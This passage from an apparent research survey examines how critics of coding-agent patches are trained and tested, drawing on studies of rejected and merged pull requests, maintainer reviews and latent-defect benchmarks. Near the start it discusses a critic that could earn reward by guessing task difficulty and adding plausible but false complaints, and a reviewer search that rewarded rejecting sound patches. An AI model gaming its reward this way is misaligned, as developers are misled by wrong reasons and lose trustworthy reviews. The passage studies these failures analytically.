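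The final reviewer looks weaker when measured on every patch it judged during the search. Of those 1,181 patches, 298 failed the tests. The reviewer accepted 35.0 percent of the passing patches and 20.8 percent of the failing ones. By those figures, it rejected about 810 patches, and only 29 percent of them had failed. Since 25 percent of all the patches failed, a rejection was very weak evidence that a particular patch was flawed. Acceptance was a little more informative, because about 17 percent of accepted patches had failed.

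The way the search selected reviewers may have encouraged this. After each replacement, it collected patches that the previous reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. Most patches that the early reviewers accepted had passed the tests, so if the collection included those, the search was rewarding reviewers for rejecting sound patches.

The coding agent did improve, passing 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1 percent), compared with 21 (75.0 percent) for an agent from a search without a reviewer. But the search with a reviewer produced the winning agent after three replacements, well before the strict reviewer appeared, so the agent's success is not evidence that stricter reviewing helps.

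### Is the stated reason correct?

A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In the to-do program example, patch B moves "5 March" to next year but misses "5 Mar". Suppose a critic rejects the patch, saying it mishandles leap years. The patch also fails the tests, so the *SWE-Critix* reward gives the critic +1, the same as if it had identified the "5 Mar" bug. A developer who acted on the critic's explanation would change the leap-year code, and "5 Mar" would still be wrong.

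This kind of reinforcement learning doesn't directly reward or penalize the explanation. An accurate analysis may be rewarded indirectly because it leads to the right verdict more often, but the critic could also earn reward by guessing the task's difficulty well and then adding a plausible complaint. Keeping the critic close to the first-stage model should preserve the style of the teacher's analyses, but it doesn't ensure that the critic's claims are true.

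The teacher's analyses may also encourage unsupported claims. The teacher compares two trajectories to explain why one passed and the other failed, but the critic later sees only one. If the decisive clue was in the other trajectory, the critic learns to state a conclusion it cannot reach from the one it sees. *SWE-Critix* evaluates only the verdicts so far, and a check of whether the analyses are coherent and supported by evidence is planned.

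Some evidence about the reasons critics give for rejecting patches comes from language models without special training as judges. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines patches for bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs. A language model rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the tests reproducing the bug. The researchers read its justifications and found that it cited compilation errors in five of them, although those patches must have compiled to pass the tests. That is only about 2 percent of the rejections, but this check catches only reasons that a successful test run contradicts, and a false claim about the root cause would be much harder to notice.

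Asking a model to explain its verdict can also change the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a buggy version of more than 700 short programs. They asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a fix. The more the prompt asked for, the more often the models misjudged the code, and they frequently rejected correct code. In the longest prompt, the verdict comes before the explanation, so the explanation can't have informed it. The *SWE-Critix* critic writes its analysis before deciding, so the effect may be smaller there. Jin and Chen's programs were much simpler than repository patches.

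Jin and Chen propose checking a model's objection by running tests on both the original code and the model's corrected version. If the original passes and the fix changes nothing covered by the requirements, the objection was probably mistaken. For a failing patch, the critic's fix can serve as the repair in the check described earlier for proposed causes, provided that it changes only what the critic objected to.

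*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tests understanding in another way, using two altered versions of each correct function. One version has a bug, and the other looks different but behaves the same as the original. A judge that understands the code should reject only the version with the bug. If it also rejects the harmless rewrite, it may have rejected the buggy version just because the code looked unfamiliar. The same test would work for repository critics, starting from patches that people have confirmed to be sound.

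Checking a critic's reasons on real failures requires a reliable account of what is wrong with each patch. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes a careful way to get one. For each failed attempt, two researchers separately examined the patch and the failed tests, then wrote a further edit that makes the patch pass the tests and meet the task's requirements. This corrective patch shows what the agent got wrong without assuming that the agent should have written the developers' solution. The researchers then looked for the false claims in the agent's reasoning that led to each defect, corrected them partway through the run, and checked whether the agent produced a better patch.

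A failed patch often contained several defects, and a false claim usually explained only some of them. This makes critics harder to grade. If a patch has two defects and the critic correctly names one, an automatic check that repairs only that defect and reruns the tests would still see them fail and wrongly reject the critique. Comparing the critique with each part of the corrective patch would allow partial credit. It would also show whether the critic had added false complaints to a true one, which the final tests alone could miss.

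Corrective patches take expert time, so they are more practical for a test set of a few hundred failures than for training on 100,000. Labeling the location of the error takes less work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that a critic should identify the decisive early step in a failed run, which would give agents a more useful training signal than one reward at the end. A location is easier to grade than a written explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that choosing a single step simplifies failures with several causes. Grading only the location also leaves part of the critic's explanation unchecked. For example, a critic could correctly point to the step where the agent edited `parse_date` but wrongly blame leap years.

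## Are rejected pull requests better evidence of real flaws?

A rejected pull request is, on its own, weaker evidence of a flaw than a failed test, because maintainers close agents' pull requests for many reasons unrelated to the code. In the studies that sort the reasons finely enough, only about 2 to 7 percent of rejections include a written objection to the code. These can be excellent examples for a critic, but finding them takes a lot of filtering.

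### What a pull request records

On GitHub, which hosts most of the projects in these studies, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request. Its page shows the old and new lines with a description of the change. Automated checks, known as continuous integration or CI, build the project and run its tests. Other people can comment on the whole change or on one line, and the contributor can add revisions. Someone then merges the change or closes the request without merging it.

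An agent's rejected pull request seems to have advantages that a benchmark failure lacks. Somebody wanted the work done, the reviewer may know the project well, and the reason for the rejection may be written down. Suppose patch C from the to-do example, which moves every past date forward, were submitted as a pull request. A maintainer might comment on the changed line in `parse_date` that it also moves dates typed with a year. That comment would identify the flaw and its location, while a failing test would show only a wrong date.

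Most research on such requests uses the dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan describe in *AIDev* (2026). It lists 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. It also includes the code changes, linked issues, events and discussion for 33,596 of these requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). The discussion has 19,450 comments on particular lines of code. AIDev doesn't include the agents' trajectories, so it is more useful for training a critic that reads patches than one that follows an agent's steps.

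The person who closes a pull request isn't always an independent judge. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that Copilot and Devin open requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. A rejected request may therefore be a draft that the developer discarded. Only 39.7 percent of the requests in the subset drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's.

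### Why agents' requests are closed

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) looked only at bug fixes. Of 3,225 fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code in the AIDev subset, maintainers rejected 1,497, or 46.41 percent. The researchers left out Codex because they couldn't reliably establish what it had contributed. Leaving it out makes the rejection rate look high for agents in general, since projects merged 82 percent of Codex's fixes.

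Two of the researchers read the discussions of 306 randomly chosen rejections, and a third settled the 93 cases on which they disagreed. They identified 14 reasons for rejection but found no clear reason for 151 requests (49.3 percent). The most common stated reason was inactivity, with 53 cases. Another 18 requests were rejected in favor of other pull requests or better alternatives. In 23 cases the agent had malfunctioned, for example by losing its session, and some of those requests contained no code.

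Only 17 of the 306 pull requests were rejected as incorrect fixes. Another 21 had failed the project's automated checks. Eight were labeled "wrong approach", which the researchers define as an issue that was resolved through a different implementation, so the agent's version may have worked too.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) included Codex and all types of task. It sampled 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 could still be opened. Of those, 228 had closed without meaningful engagement from any person. The paper reports this as 38 percent, which is the share of all 600, but it is 40.6 percent of the 562 that could be read. Another 142 were duplicates. One maintainer closed a request because another request had combined its changes with related ones, so the "rejected" code may well have ended up in the project.

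Code problems were the recorded reason for 133 rejections, and 99 of those were failed builds or tests. Even this group may contain sound code. Ehsani and colleagues' example is a maintainer telling Copilot to fix the merge conflicts or close the request, and a good patch can have a merge conflict because someone else changed the same lines. Four other requests were rejected over licensing, for example because nobody had signed the project's contributor agreement.

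The share of rejections that researchers can explain depends on where they look. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 from human developers. They found no feedback for 69.0 percent of the agents' rejections, and for 82.6 percent of Codex's. But *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) attributes 50 of 91 unmerged Codex fixes to failed tests. Nakashima and colleagues relied on the discussion and had no category for failed checks, so failed tests probably explain some of the rejections for which they found no feedback.

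Rejection without feedback isn't unique to agents, since Nakashima and colleagues also found no feedback for 62.4 percent of the rejected pull requests from human developers. Some agent requests were never meant to be merged. In 2.9 percent of the agents' rejected requests, somebody was trying out a tool, and one author wrote that the request was just an experiment to see how Copilot would cope. Devin also closes its own requests after seven days without activity, which helps explain why inactivity accounts for 32.1 percent of its rejections.

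*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most generous count. The researchers inspected 717 requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, of which 353 were rejected. They judged 126 of those (35.7 percent) to be failures by the agent, based on failed checks or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2 percent were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication, and 33.1 percent had no visible reason. The researchers say they first removed requests without any human comments, which should raise the share of rejections with a clear cause. But the filter must have missed many requests without comments, because a third of the remaining rejections had neither comments nor failed checks.

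Maintainers merge human developers' pull requests slightly more often than similar ones written with a coding agent. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 Claude Code requests with 567 that the same developers had written without it for the same projects. Maintainers merged 475 of the Claude Code requests (83.8 percent) and 516 of the others (91.0 percent). Matching by author removes much of the effect of a contributor's reputation, so the gap is probably due to differences in the requests themselves. The relevant difference could be size rather than correctness, because Claude Code's requests added twice as many lines (a median of 48 compared with 24), and maintainers rejected some as too large. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code requests, 59 had no explanation and only four had a recorded technical objection.

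### How many rejections document a flaw?

The published counts allow a rough estimate. I count a reviewer's written objection if it called the code incorrect, incomplete, badly designed or based on a misunderstanding.

 For Abujadallah and colleagues, that gives 17 incorrect fixes, two that left out key functionality, two based on a misreading and one that broke something else:

(17 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 306 = 22 / 306 = 7.2 percent.

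Adding the 21 failed checks gives 43 of 306, or 14.1 percent. Ehsani and colleagues report 19 incorrect and 15 incomplete implementations, which together make up 34 of 562, or 6.0 percent. Including the 99 failed builds and tests raises this to 23.7 percent. The table includes the other studies.

| Study | Rejections read | Written objection to the code | Written objection or failed checks | No reason or no review |
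|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 7.2% | 14.1% | 49.3% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 6.0% | 23.7% | 40.6% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, agents only | 545 | 2.2% | Not counted | 69.0% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 4.3% | Not counted | 64.1% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | Not separated | 35.7% | 33.1% |

The AIDev subset contains 31,284 closed pull requests, of which 24,014 were merged and 7,270 rejected. At rates of 2.2 to 7.2 percent, about 160 to 520 of the rejected requests would have a written objection to the code. Including failed checks raises the range to 14.1 to 35.7 percent, or roughly 1,000 to 2,600 requests. These ranges are imprecise because the studies cover different agents and tasks, and four of the five draw on the same dataset.

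The share of rejected code that is flawed is probably higher than this, since maintainers can close a patch they know is bad without saying why. If the unexplained rejections resembled the explained ones, the share with a code problem would be 28 percent (43 of 155) by Abujadallah and colleagues' count and 40 percent (133 of 334) by Ehsani and colleagues'. But nobody knows whether they do, and a critic can't learn what is wrong with a patch from an unexplained rejection.

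A builder who labelled every rejected request as flawed would therefore have documentation for at most about a third of the labels. By comparison, up to 35 percent of the best agents' failures on SWE-bench Verified may be false because the tests are too strict, which is a serious problem, but most of those failure labels would still be correct.

### Flaws that people repaired before merging

Merged requests are not reliable examples of sound code either, at least in their first version. Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1 percent of the merged Claude Code requests had commits (saved sets of changes) added after the first one. Bug fixes were the most common kind of revision, at 47.7 percent. If that share applies to all the revised requests, about 100 of the 475 merged requests had a bug fixed after the first commit. Only one of the 92 rejections had a recorded complaint about a bug.

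Some of those repairs may have come from the agent or its user before anyone else read the code. Peralta and colleagues counted only visible involvement by reviewers, and found it in 56 of 364 merged requests (15.4 percent). In half of these, a reviewer gave feedback and the agent revised its work. In the other half, a reviewer changed the code directly. The changes often addressed missing tests, CI settings or the project's conventions, and less often core functionality. Reviewers were involved in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged requests but only one of Codex's 167.

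A pull request that was repaired may be more useful for training a critic than one that was rejected. It can contain the flawed version, the objection and a corrected version that the project accepted, much like the corrective patches that researchers otherwise write by hand. The supply is also larger. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) found line comments on 2,035 merged pull requests in the AIDev subset, compared with 483 rejected ones. Anyone building a training set would need to label the first version as flawed only where a later commit corrects an error, because many revisions just rename a variable or add documentation.

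### A filter for usable cases

A workable filter for rejections has four steps:

1. Remove requests that closed without a useful explanation, along with duplicates and experiments. Nakashima and colleagues tested simple rules for the first group. One removes requests that their own author closed within seven days, and a more cautious one removes those closed within 45 days by someone who never commented. The cautious rule reached 73.0 percent precision, averaged over explained and unexplained cases, so a person or a model still has to read what remains.
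2. Keep a request only if a person made a substantive technical objection, saying what the code does wrong or when it fails. A remark that the team went another way doesn't count.
3. Tie the objection to the lines it concerns, in the version the reviewer read. AIDev stores the surrounding code with each line comment, which matters because the agent may have changed those lines afterwards.
4. Confirm the objection by running the code where possible. For patch C, a short test would enter "5 March 2024" and check that the date stays the same. The test should fail with the patch and pass once someone has repaired the alleged flaw.

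The second step is difficult because the author of a comment may not be an outside reviewer, or even a person. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) analysed 92,042 line comments on agents' pull requests after removing those from accounts marked as bots. Of the remaining comments, 2.3 percent were still formatted like the output of AI review tools, and a critic trained on them would partly learn to copy another AI critic. Farrag also estimates that the people who had delegated the task to the agent wrote 36 percent of the comments. This is less of a problem because they know what they asked for, though they may be quicker to accept code that does what they had in mind.

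Running the code is worth the effort because people who only read a pull request can disagree widely about it. In *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026), two people judged whether 25 pull requests contained suitable evidence that the change had been checked. Their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.154). Judging whether code is wrong is a different question, but it depends on the same descriptions, changes and incomplete discussion.

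The filter removes nearly all of the original 33,596 requests. The 483 rejected requests with line comments are 6.6 percent of the 7,270 rejections. Haider and Zimmermann used a language model to sort the comments by theme, and the main theme was core implementation, which includes functional correctness, in 46.5 percent of all the requests with line comments. If the same share holds for the 483, about 225 remain. If tests could confirm half of these, which is only a guess, about 110 would be left. A builder could relax the third step and accept general comments that clearly describe a flaw, but would then have to find the lines afterwards.

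### What the filter leaves out

The remaining cases would come mostly from projects where people explain their decisions. In the AIDev sample that Dautovi and Wu scored, a single repository supplied 24.8 percent of the pull requests, so a dataset builder would need to limit the number of cases per project. Codex would probably be underrepresented, because most of its 2,989 rejections, about two in five of the 7,270 total, have no written feedback.

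Reviewers also can only describe flaws they notice, which favours errors visible on the changed lines. The Django patch, for example, changed the output of `escape()` but not the code in another file that relied on it. That file has no changed line to comment on, so a reviewer who looks only at the patch may never think of it. By Farrag's automatic measure, only 6.5 percent of line comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. The measure misses many such references, so the true share is higher, but most comments probably still concern the change itself.

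The filter also loses patches so bad that nobody explained the problem, and patches too large to review. Running the code to confirm each flaw then removes many objections to design or maintainability, because no simple test can settle them. A critic trained on the remaining patches would learn the errors that a careful reader can point to and a test can reproduce. A builder who also wants the design objections should keep them as a separate set, ideally with a second reviewer's opinion on each.

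### Compared with failed tests

Test failures are far more plentiful than confirmed cases from rejected pull requests. CoderForge-Preview alone has 102,990 failures, while the whole AIDev subset might yield about 110 confirmed cases. The supply of pull requests is growing, as Farrag's 92,042 comments show, but someone still has to read each new case and often rebuild the project. Failed benchmark attempts come with an environment that already runs.

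The two sources also overlap considerably. Failed checks make up 21 of the 43 documented code problems in Abujadallah and colleagues' sample and 99 of the 133 in Ehsani and colleagues'. In these cases an automated test or build caught the problem, much as on a benchmark. The label may even be less reliable than a benchmark's, because checks can fail through infrastructure faults, and a project's ordinary checks usually include no test written for the issue. Only the written objections add much as a source of flaws that tests miss.

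Those objections do cover a wider range. Haider and Zimmermann found that security was the main theme in 5.59 percent of the rejected requests with line comments, compared with 3.05 percent of the merged ones. For build and configuration problems, the shares were 3.11 and 1.57 percent. The security figure represents only about 27 rejected requests, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the differences are suggestive at most. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) also reports that 46.7 percent of Cursor's rejected security changes were labelled as introducing bugs or breaking interfaces that other code uses. Benchmark tests would catch some of these errors, but only if the test writers had thought to check for them.

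Reviewers also often comment on poor documentation, needless code and poor structure, and a patch with any of these faults can pass every test. Whether a critic should object to them depends on its purpose. If it is meant to find incorrect behaviour, training it on these comments could teach it to reject working code over style. Reviewers seem to treat these faults as fixable, since documentation was the main theme in 12.48 percent of merged requests with line comments and only 6.42 percent of rejected ones.

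Given these numbers, it makes sense to train mainly on test failures and keep the confirmed pull requests for testing the critic. About a hundred carefully checked cases are too few to teach a large model much, but they are enough to detect a large drop in performance. If a critic caught 64 percent of the flaws in 110 such requests, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, assuming the cases were independent. The test set would also need sound requests from the same projects, checked just as carefully.

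## Which flaws appear only after the tests have passed?

Flaws that appear only after the tests have passed mostly concern things the issue doesn't mention, such as unusual inputs and environments, security, and how easy the code is to maintain. They differ from the false passes described earlier, where the patch doesn't fully resolve the stated issue. Maintainers catch some of these flaws when they read the patch. Others are latent defects, which get through both tests and review and show up only later.

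### What maintainers refuse

The most direct evidence on code review comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest, three projects that supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

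The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issues were open, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR also included 47 patches that the projects had merged, to measure how often maintainers reject work that had already been accepted.

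The reviewers accepted only 68 percent of the original patches. METR's averages imply that they accepted about 37 percent of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Dividing 37 by 68 to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing gives 54 percent, so close to half of the passing patches would still be rejected.

The maintainers could choose among three reasons for refusing a patch: it didn't properly solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. METR reports that Claude Opus 4 got few more patches through review than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many fewer of its patches failed the tests and many more were refused only for poor quality. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality and that GPT-5 was weaker in quality than Anthropic's models. If that pattern holds for newer agents,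 a growing share of their refused patches will work but be unpleasant to maintain.

Several features of the study may have made the agents look worse than they would in practice. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments, and METR expects that better prompts would remove many of the quality problems. Some maintainers may have recognised the original patches, which would raise the baseline. Maintainers had no automated checks to consult, although they knew that the patches had passed tests. The models are also now old. Three projects are a narrow sample.

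METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one of those issues, which suggests a much lower rate of false failures than the audits described earlier did. With so few issues, though, the true rate could be nearly one in five.

Maintainers refused roughly 165 of the study's passing patches, and most of these refusals come with a reason. That is more than the 110 or so confirmed cases that the whole AIDev subset might yield. But maintainers also refused a third of the merged human patches, so someone building a critic would want a second opinion on each refusal, especially those about quality.

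### Defects that surface months later

A contributor to pytest changed how the tool recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds the libraries for one project. The new code looked for a standard marker file, and the change passed its tests and review. Twenty-three days later, users reported that pytest was collecting test files from their installed packages. Environments made with conda, a popular package manager, did not contain the marker, so pytest did not recognise them. Another pull request fixed the problem two days later.

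Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, built a benchmark called Foresight-SWE from 212 pairs of pull requests. In each pair, the second pull request repairs a defect that the first introduced. An agent receives only the first task. The researchers run the tests from both pull requests on its patch to check whether it solves the task and avoids the defect.

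They built the pairs in four steps:

1. They searched 35 projects for candidate pairs. Some developers name the change that caused a bug. For the rest, the researchers used SZZ, a method that takes the lines a repair changed and looks up which earlier change wrote them. This gave 11,609 candidates.
2. Language models checked that the second pull request repairs a real defect, that someone could have anticipated it, and that the first pull request caused it. This left 2,262 pairs.
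3. The researchers rebuilt each project as it stood before and after each pull request. The tests from each one had to fail before it and pass after it. The second one's tests also had to fail straight after the first, as a sign that the defect was already there. This left 815 pairs.
4. A language model wrote a description of the first task that neither reveals the defect nor prescribes the design that caused it. After further checks 492 pairs remained, and the researchers drew the final 212 from these.

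The median gap between the two pull requests was 88 days, and the longest was 1,215 days. Just over half of the tasks are in Python, and the others are in JavaScript, TypeScript and Go.

More than 90 percent of the mined pairs rely on SZZ, which often identifies the wrong change as the cause of a bug, for example one that only moved the faulty lines. Patel and colleagues tested SZZ on 376 bugs whose cause a maintainer had named. It proposed a cause for 262 of them and was wrong about 90. Filtering with the language models removed 77 of the 90 wrong pairs and 18 of the 172 correct ones. Of the 167 pairs that remained, 13 (7.8 percent) were wrong. Finally, a co-author who had not helped build the benchmark examined a tenth of its instances and confirmed the link in 90.9 percent of them.

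The eleven models tested resolved the stated task in 60.7 percent of cases on average, but both resolved it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8 percent. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, in 24.5 percent of cases. Qwen3.8 Flash Next resolved the most tasks, 92.0 percent, and did both in 20.8 percent.

All eleven models failed one task about a library that builds classes from lists of fields. The task was to run a user's callback function before checking the order of the fields. Users often wrote callbacks that return a Python generator, which a program can read only once. The reordered code read it twice and found nothing the second time. The developers later fixed this with one line that stores the generator's output before the code uses it.

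The agents could usually repair such defects once told about them. When Patel and colleagues described the later defect to five of the models, they repaired it in 91.2 percent of cases. The same five had avoided it in only 19.9 percent of cases when nobody mentioned it. The comparison is a little uneven because the informed agents had one job instead of two and started from a later version of the code. Even so, a gap this large suggests that recognising the problem is the hard part, and a critic could help with that.

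Models did worse on silent defects, where the program returns a wrong answer without an error. They resolved the task and avoided the defect in 12.5 percent of these cases, compared with 18.5 percent when the defect caused a visible error. Users are likely to notice silent defects later, so the defects agents miss most are probably among the more harmful.

### Would it help to ask agents to look ahead?

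Patel and colleagues tried two ways of making agents more careful. The first was a proactive prompt, which instructed the agent to read how other code uses the part it was changing and identify cases the description left out, while staying within the scope of the request. The second was self-review, in which the same agent inspected its submitted patch using the review commands built into Claude Code and Codex, then repaired any problems it found.

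The last column below is the first percentage minus the second. It gives the share of runs in which the patch passes its own tests but fails at least one later test.

| Model | Setting | Resolves the task | Also avoids the later defect | Passes its own tests, fails a later one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No help | 84.4% | 18.4% | 66.0% |
| | Proactive prompt | 82.6% | 31.6% | 50.9% |
| | Self-review | 69.8% | 24.1% | 45.8% |
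| | Both | 70.3% | 32.6% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No help | 77.8% | 24.5% | 53.3% |
| | Proactive prompt | 75.5% | 32.6% | 42.9% |
| | Self-review | 68.4% | 35.9% | 32.6% |
| | Both | 64.6% | 35.9% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No help | 59.9% | 17.0% | 42.9% |
| | Proactive prompt | 44.8% | 13.7% | 31.1% |
| | Self-review | 57.1% | 18.4% | 38.7% |
| | Both | 42.5% | 14.2% | 28.3% |

The prompt helped the two stronger models considerably but lowered their scores on the original task by about 2 points. It did not help Claude Sonnet 5, whose score on the original task fell by 15 points. Review skills produced small to moderate gains for all three models, although Patel and colleagues write in their introduction that these skills did not help. With 212 tasks, the 1.4-point gain for Claude Sonnet 5 could easily be chance, but the 11.3-point gain for Claude Opus 5 probably isn't.

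Self-review also made every model fail more of the original tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped by almost 15 points, so the review led it to break many patches that had been passing. The agent both raised the objections and acted on them, so the results don't show whether the objections were wrong or the repairs were clumsy. One example suggests the repairs were at fault. In aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, Claude Opus 5 with the proactive prompt anticipated the later defect, but it also tidied up other code and broke the tests for the original task. If a separate critic only commented, the developer could accept the change that addressed the defect and reject the tidying.

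### A supply of labelled latent defects

The same subtraction works for all eleven models. Every run that counts as avoiding the later defect must also have resolved the task, so

60.7 − 14.8 ≈ 46 percent

of runs produced a patch that passed its own tests and failed a later one. Eleven models at 212 tasks make 2,332 runs, of which about 1,070 ended this way. Ordinary collections would file all of these patches under successes.

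These patches come with much of what a critic's training data needs: a test that exposes the flaw, a description of the flaw by the people who repaired it, and the repair itself. The median repair is 15 lines long. In about 346 runs, the agent passed both sets of tests. When a patch from one of these runs is for the same task as a patch that failed, the two make a matched pair, like those from mixed-outcome tasks.

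Some of the 1,070 may contain no defect, because the later tests come from a newer version of the project. A test could call a function that the developers added between the two pull requests, and then no patch to the older version could pass it. The missing function would also make the test fail right after the first pull request, so a failure at that point doesn't rule this out. A builder could catch these cases by applying the later repair to the older version and rerunning the tests, but Patel and colleagues don't list this check among their conditions. The problem can't affect most of the tests, though, because Claude Opus 5, with both kinds of help, passed an average of 53 percent of the later tests per task.

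The agent's flaw may also differ from the one the developers described. They were writing about their own code, and an agent that approached the task differently could fail the same test for another reason. The repair check described earlier can show whether the description fits the agent's flaw.

It's also unclear how many of these defects originated with the agents. The tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen the first pull request during training and repeated the developers' code, including the defect. Without the proactive prompt, Claude Opus 5 took the same approach as the developers in the aiohttp task. A critic trained on such copies would still learn about real flaws, but ones that humans introduced. If an agent makes a mistake that the developers never made, no later test exists to reveal it.

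### How many confirmed bugs do reviewers find?

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes CRBugBench, which tests whether a reviewing agent notices a human-confirmed bug. It has 1,000 changes from 98 public projects. In half of the changes, a human reviewer spotted the bug before the merge and the contributor dealt with it. In the other half, somebody reported the bug after the merge, and the researchers traced it back to the change using the SZZ algorithm and a language model. The agent gets the change and the repository, isn't told that there is a bug, and lists its comments in order of severity. Three language models then judge whether any comment matches the known bug.

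The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in GitHub's Copilot tool, named the bug within its first five comments in 79.6 percent of cases where people had caught it before the merge and 64.2 percent of cases where they had caught it afterwards. The average over both groups rose from 47.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9 percent with Claude Opus 5, which was released about five months later.

The results are much lower in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). It took bugs from SWE-bench Verified and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, which gave 174 reviews to perform. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1 percent, although the judges considered 78 percent of its comments useful.

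Most of this difference probably comes from the models and the mix of bugs. GPT-5-mini took part in both studies, which allows a rough comparison:

| Bugs | Best result | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench, found before the merge | 79.6% (Claude Opus 5) | 54.7% |
| CRBugBench, found after the merge | 64.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 33.4% |
| CR-Bench-v2, found after the merge | 33.7% (GPT-5-mini) | 33.7% |

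The same model scored almost the same on CR-Bench-v2 and CRBugBench for bugs that human reviewers had missed. The match is partly luck, because the software around the model differed, and Pereira and colleagues counted every comment, not just the first five. But it suggests that a newer model would score considerably higher on CR-Bench-v2. Bugs found before the merge also raise CRBugBench's average. These bugs can be noticed by reading the change, because a person found each of them that way.

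Neither study shows how well reviewers catch agents' mistakes. The bugs in CR-Bench-v2 are older than SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, so people almost certainly wrote the buggy code. Yang and colleagues don't say who wrote the changes in their study. These date from 2015 to 2026, so people must have written many of them, and agents may have written some of the recent ones.

CRBugBench also measures only how many known bugs an agent finds. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change, and the benchmark doesn't check whether comments that don't match a known bug are right. An agent could therefore raise its score by writing more comments, up to the limit of five. When only the first comment counts, Claude Opus 5 found 48.3 percent of the bugs caught before the merge and 36.2 percent of those caught later.

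Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 800 changes from two very large private code bases at one company, and performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. On GitHub, 46.1 percent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8 percent in the private code. Finding the others required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program. Only 8 percent of the reviewers' steps executed code. Reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of runs but named the bug in only 56.2 percent.

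Some reviewers accepted claims about the code without checking them. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change's description both said it worked. Agents often write confident descriptions of their own patches, so a critic of their work will regularly encounter this problem. Training examples with wrong descriptions might teach the critic to check such claims.

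A stricter way to evaluate a review is to check whether it leads to a good repair. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), by Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, does this with tests based on human reviewers' comments. One agent reviews the change, another revises the code according to the review, and the tests then run on the result. Four review tools together solved only about 40 percent of the tasks, but a failure doesn't always mean that the review missed the flaw. In one task, a human reviewer wanted to remove a 200-character limit on a database field. Claude Code noticed the limit but suggested raising it, so the revised code still failed the test.

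### Real bugs that nobody fixes

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely the bugs a reviewer finds by searching a whole project match the ones maintainers care about. The study covers 2,457 bugs that were present in versions of 20 projects from 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed in the next 18 months. Ten models searched those versions, a few files at a time.

The best run found 20.8 percent of the maintainers' bugs. At most 8.1 percent of the findings in any run matched one of those bugs, but most of the others were real. A panel of language models tried to reproduce a sample of findings and confirmed 84 percent of those that matched no maintainer fix. A person who checked 180 findings agreed with the panel on 93 percent of the cases where both reached a verdict.

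Maintainers will eventually fix more of these bugs, so 18 months is a short wait. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect search for the bugs that people fix within five to ten years would score only 26 to 47 percent on this measure. But at the current pace, maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least a decade.

The agents also report different kinds of bugs from those maintainers fix. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons make up 18.5 percent of what agents report and 9.9 percent of what maintainers fix. Maintainers more often repair code that fails to handle a kind of input it should support, which accounts for 18.0 percent of their fixes and 7.7 percent of the agents' findings. The bugs maintainers fix also more often depend on a particular environment (10.8 percent compared with 4.7 percent), like pytest's trouble with conda, or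 become visible only when a person looks at the output.

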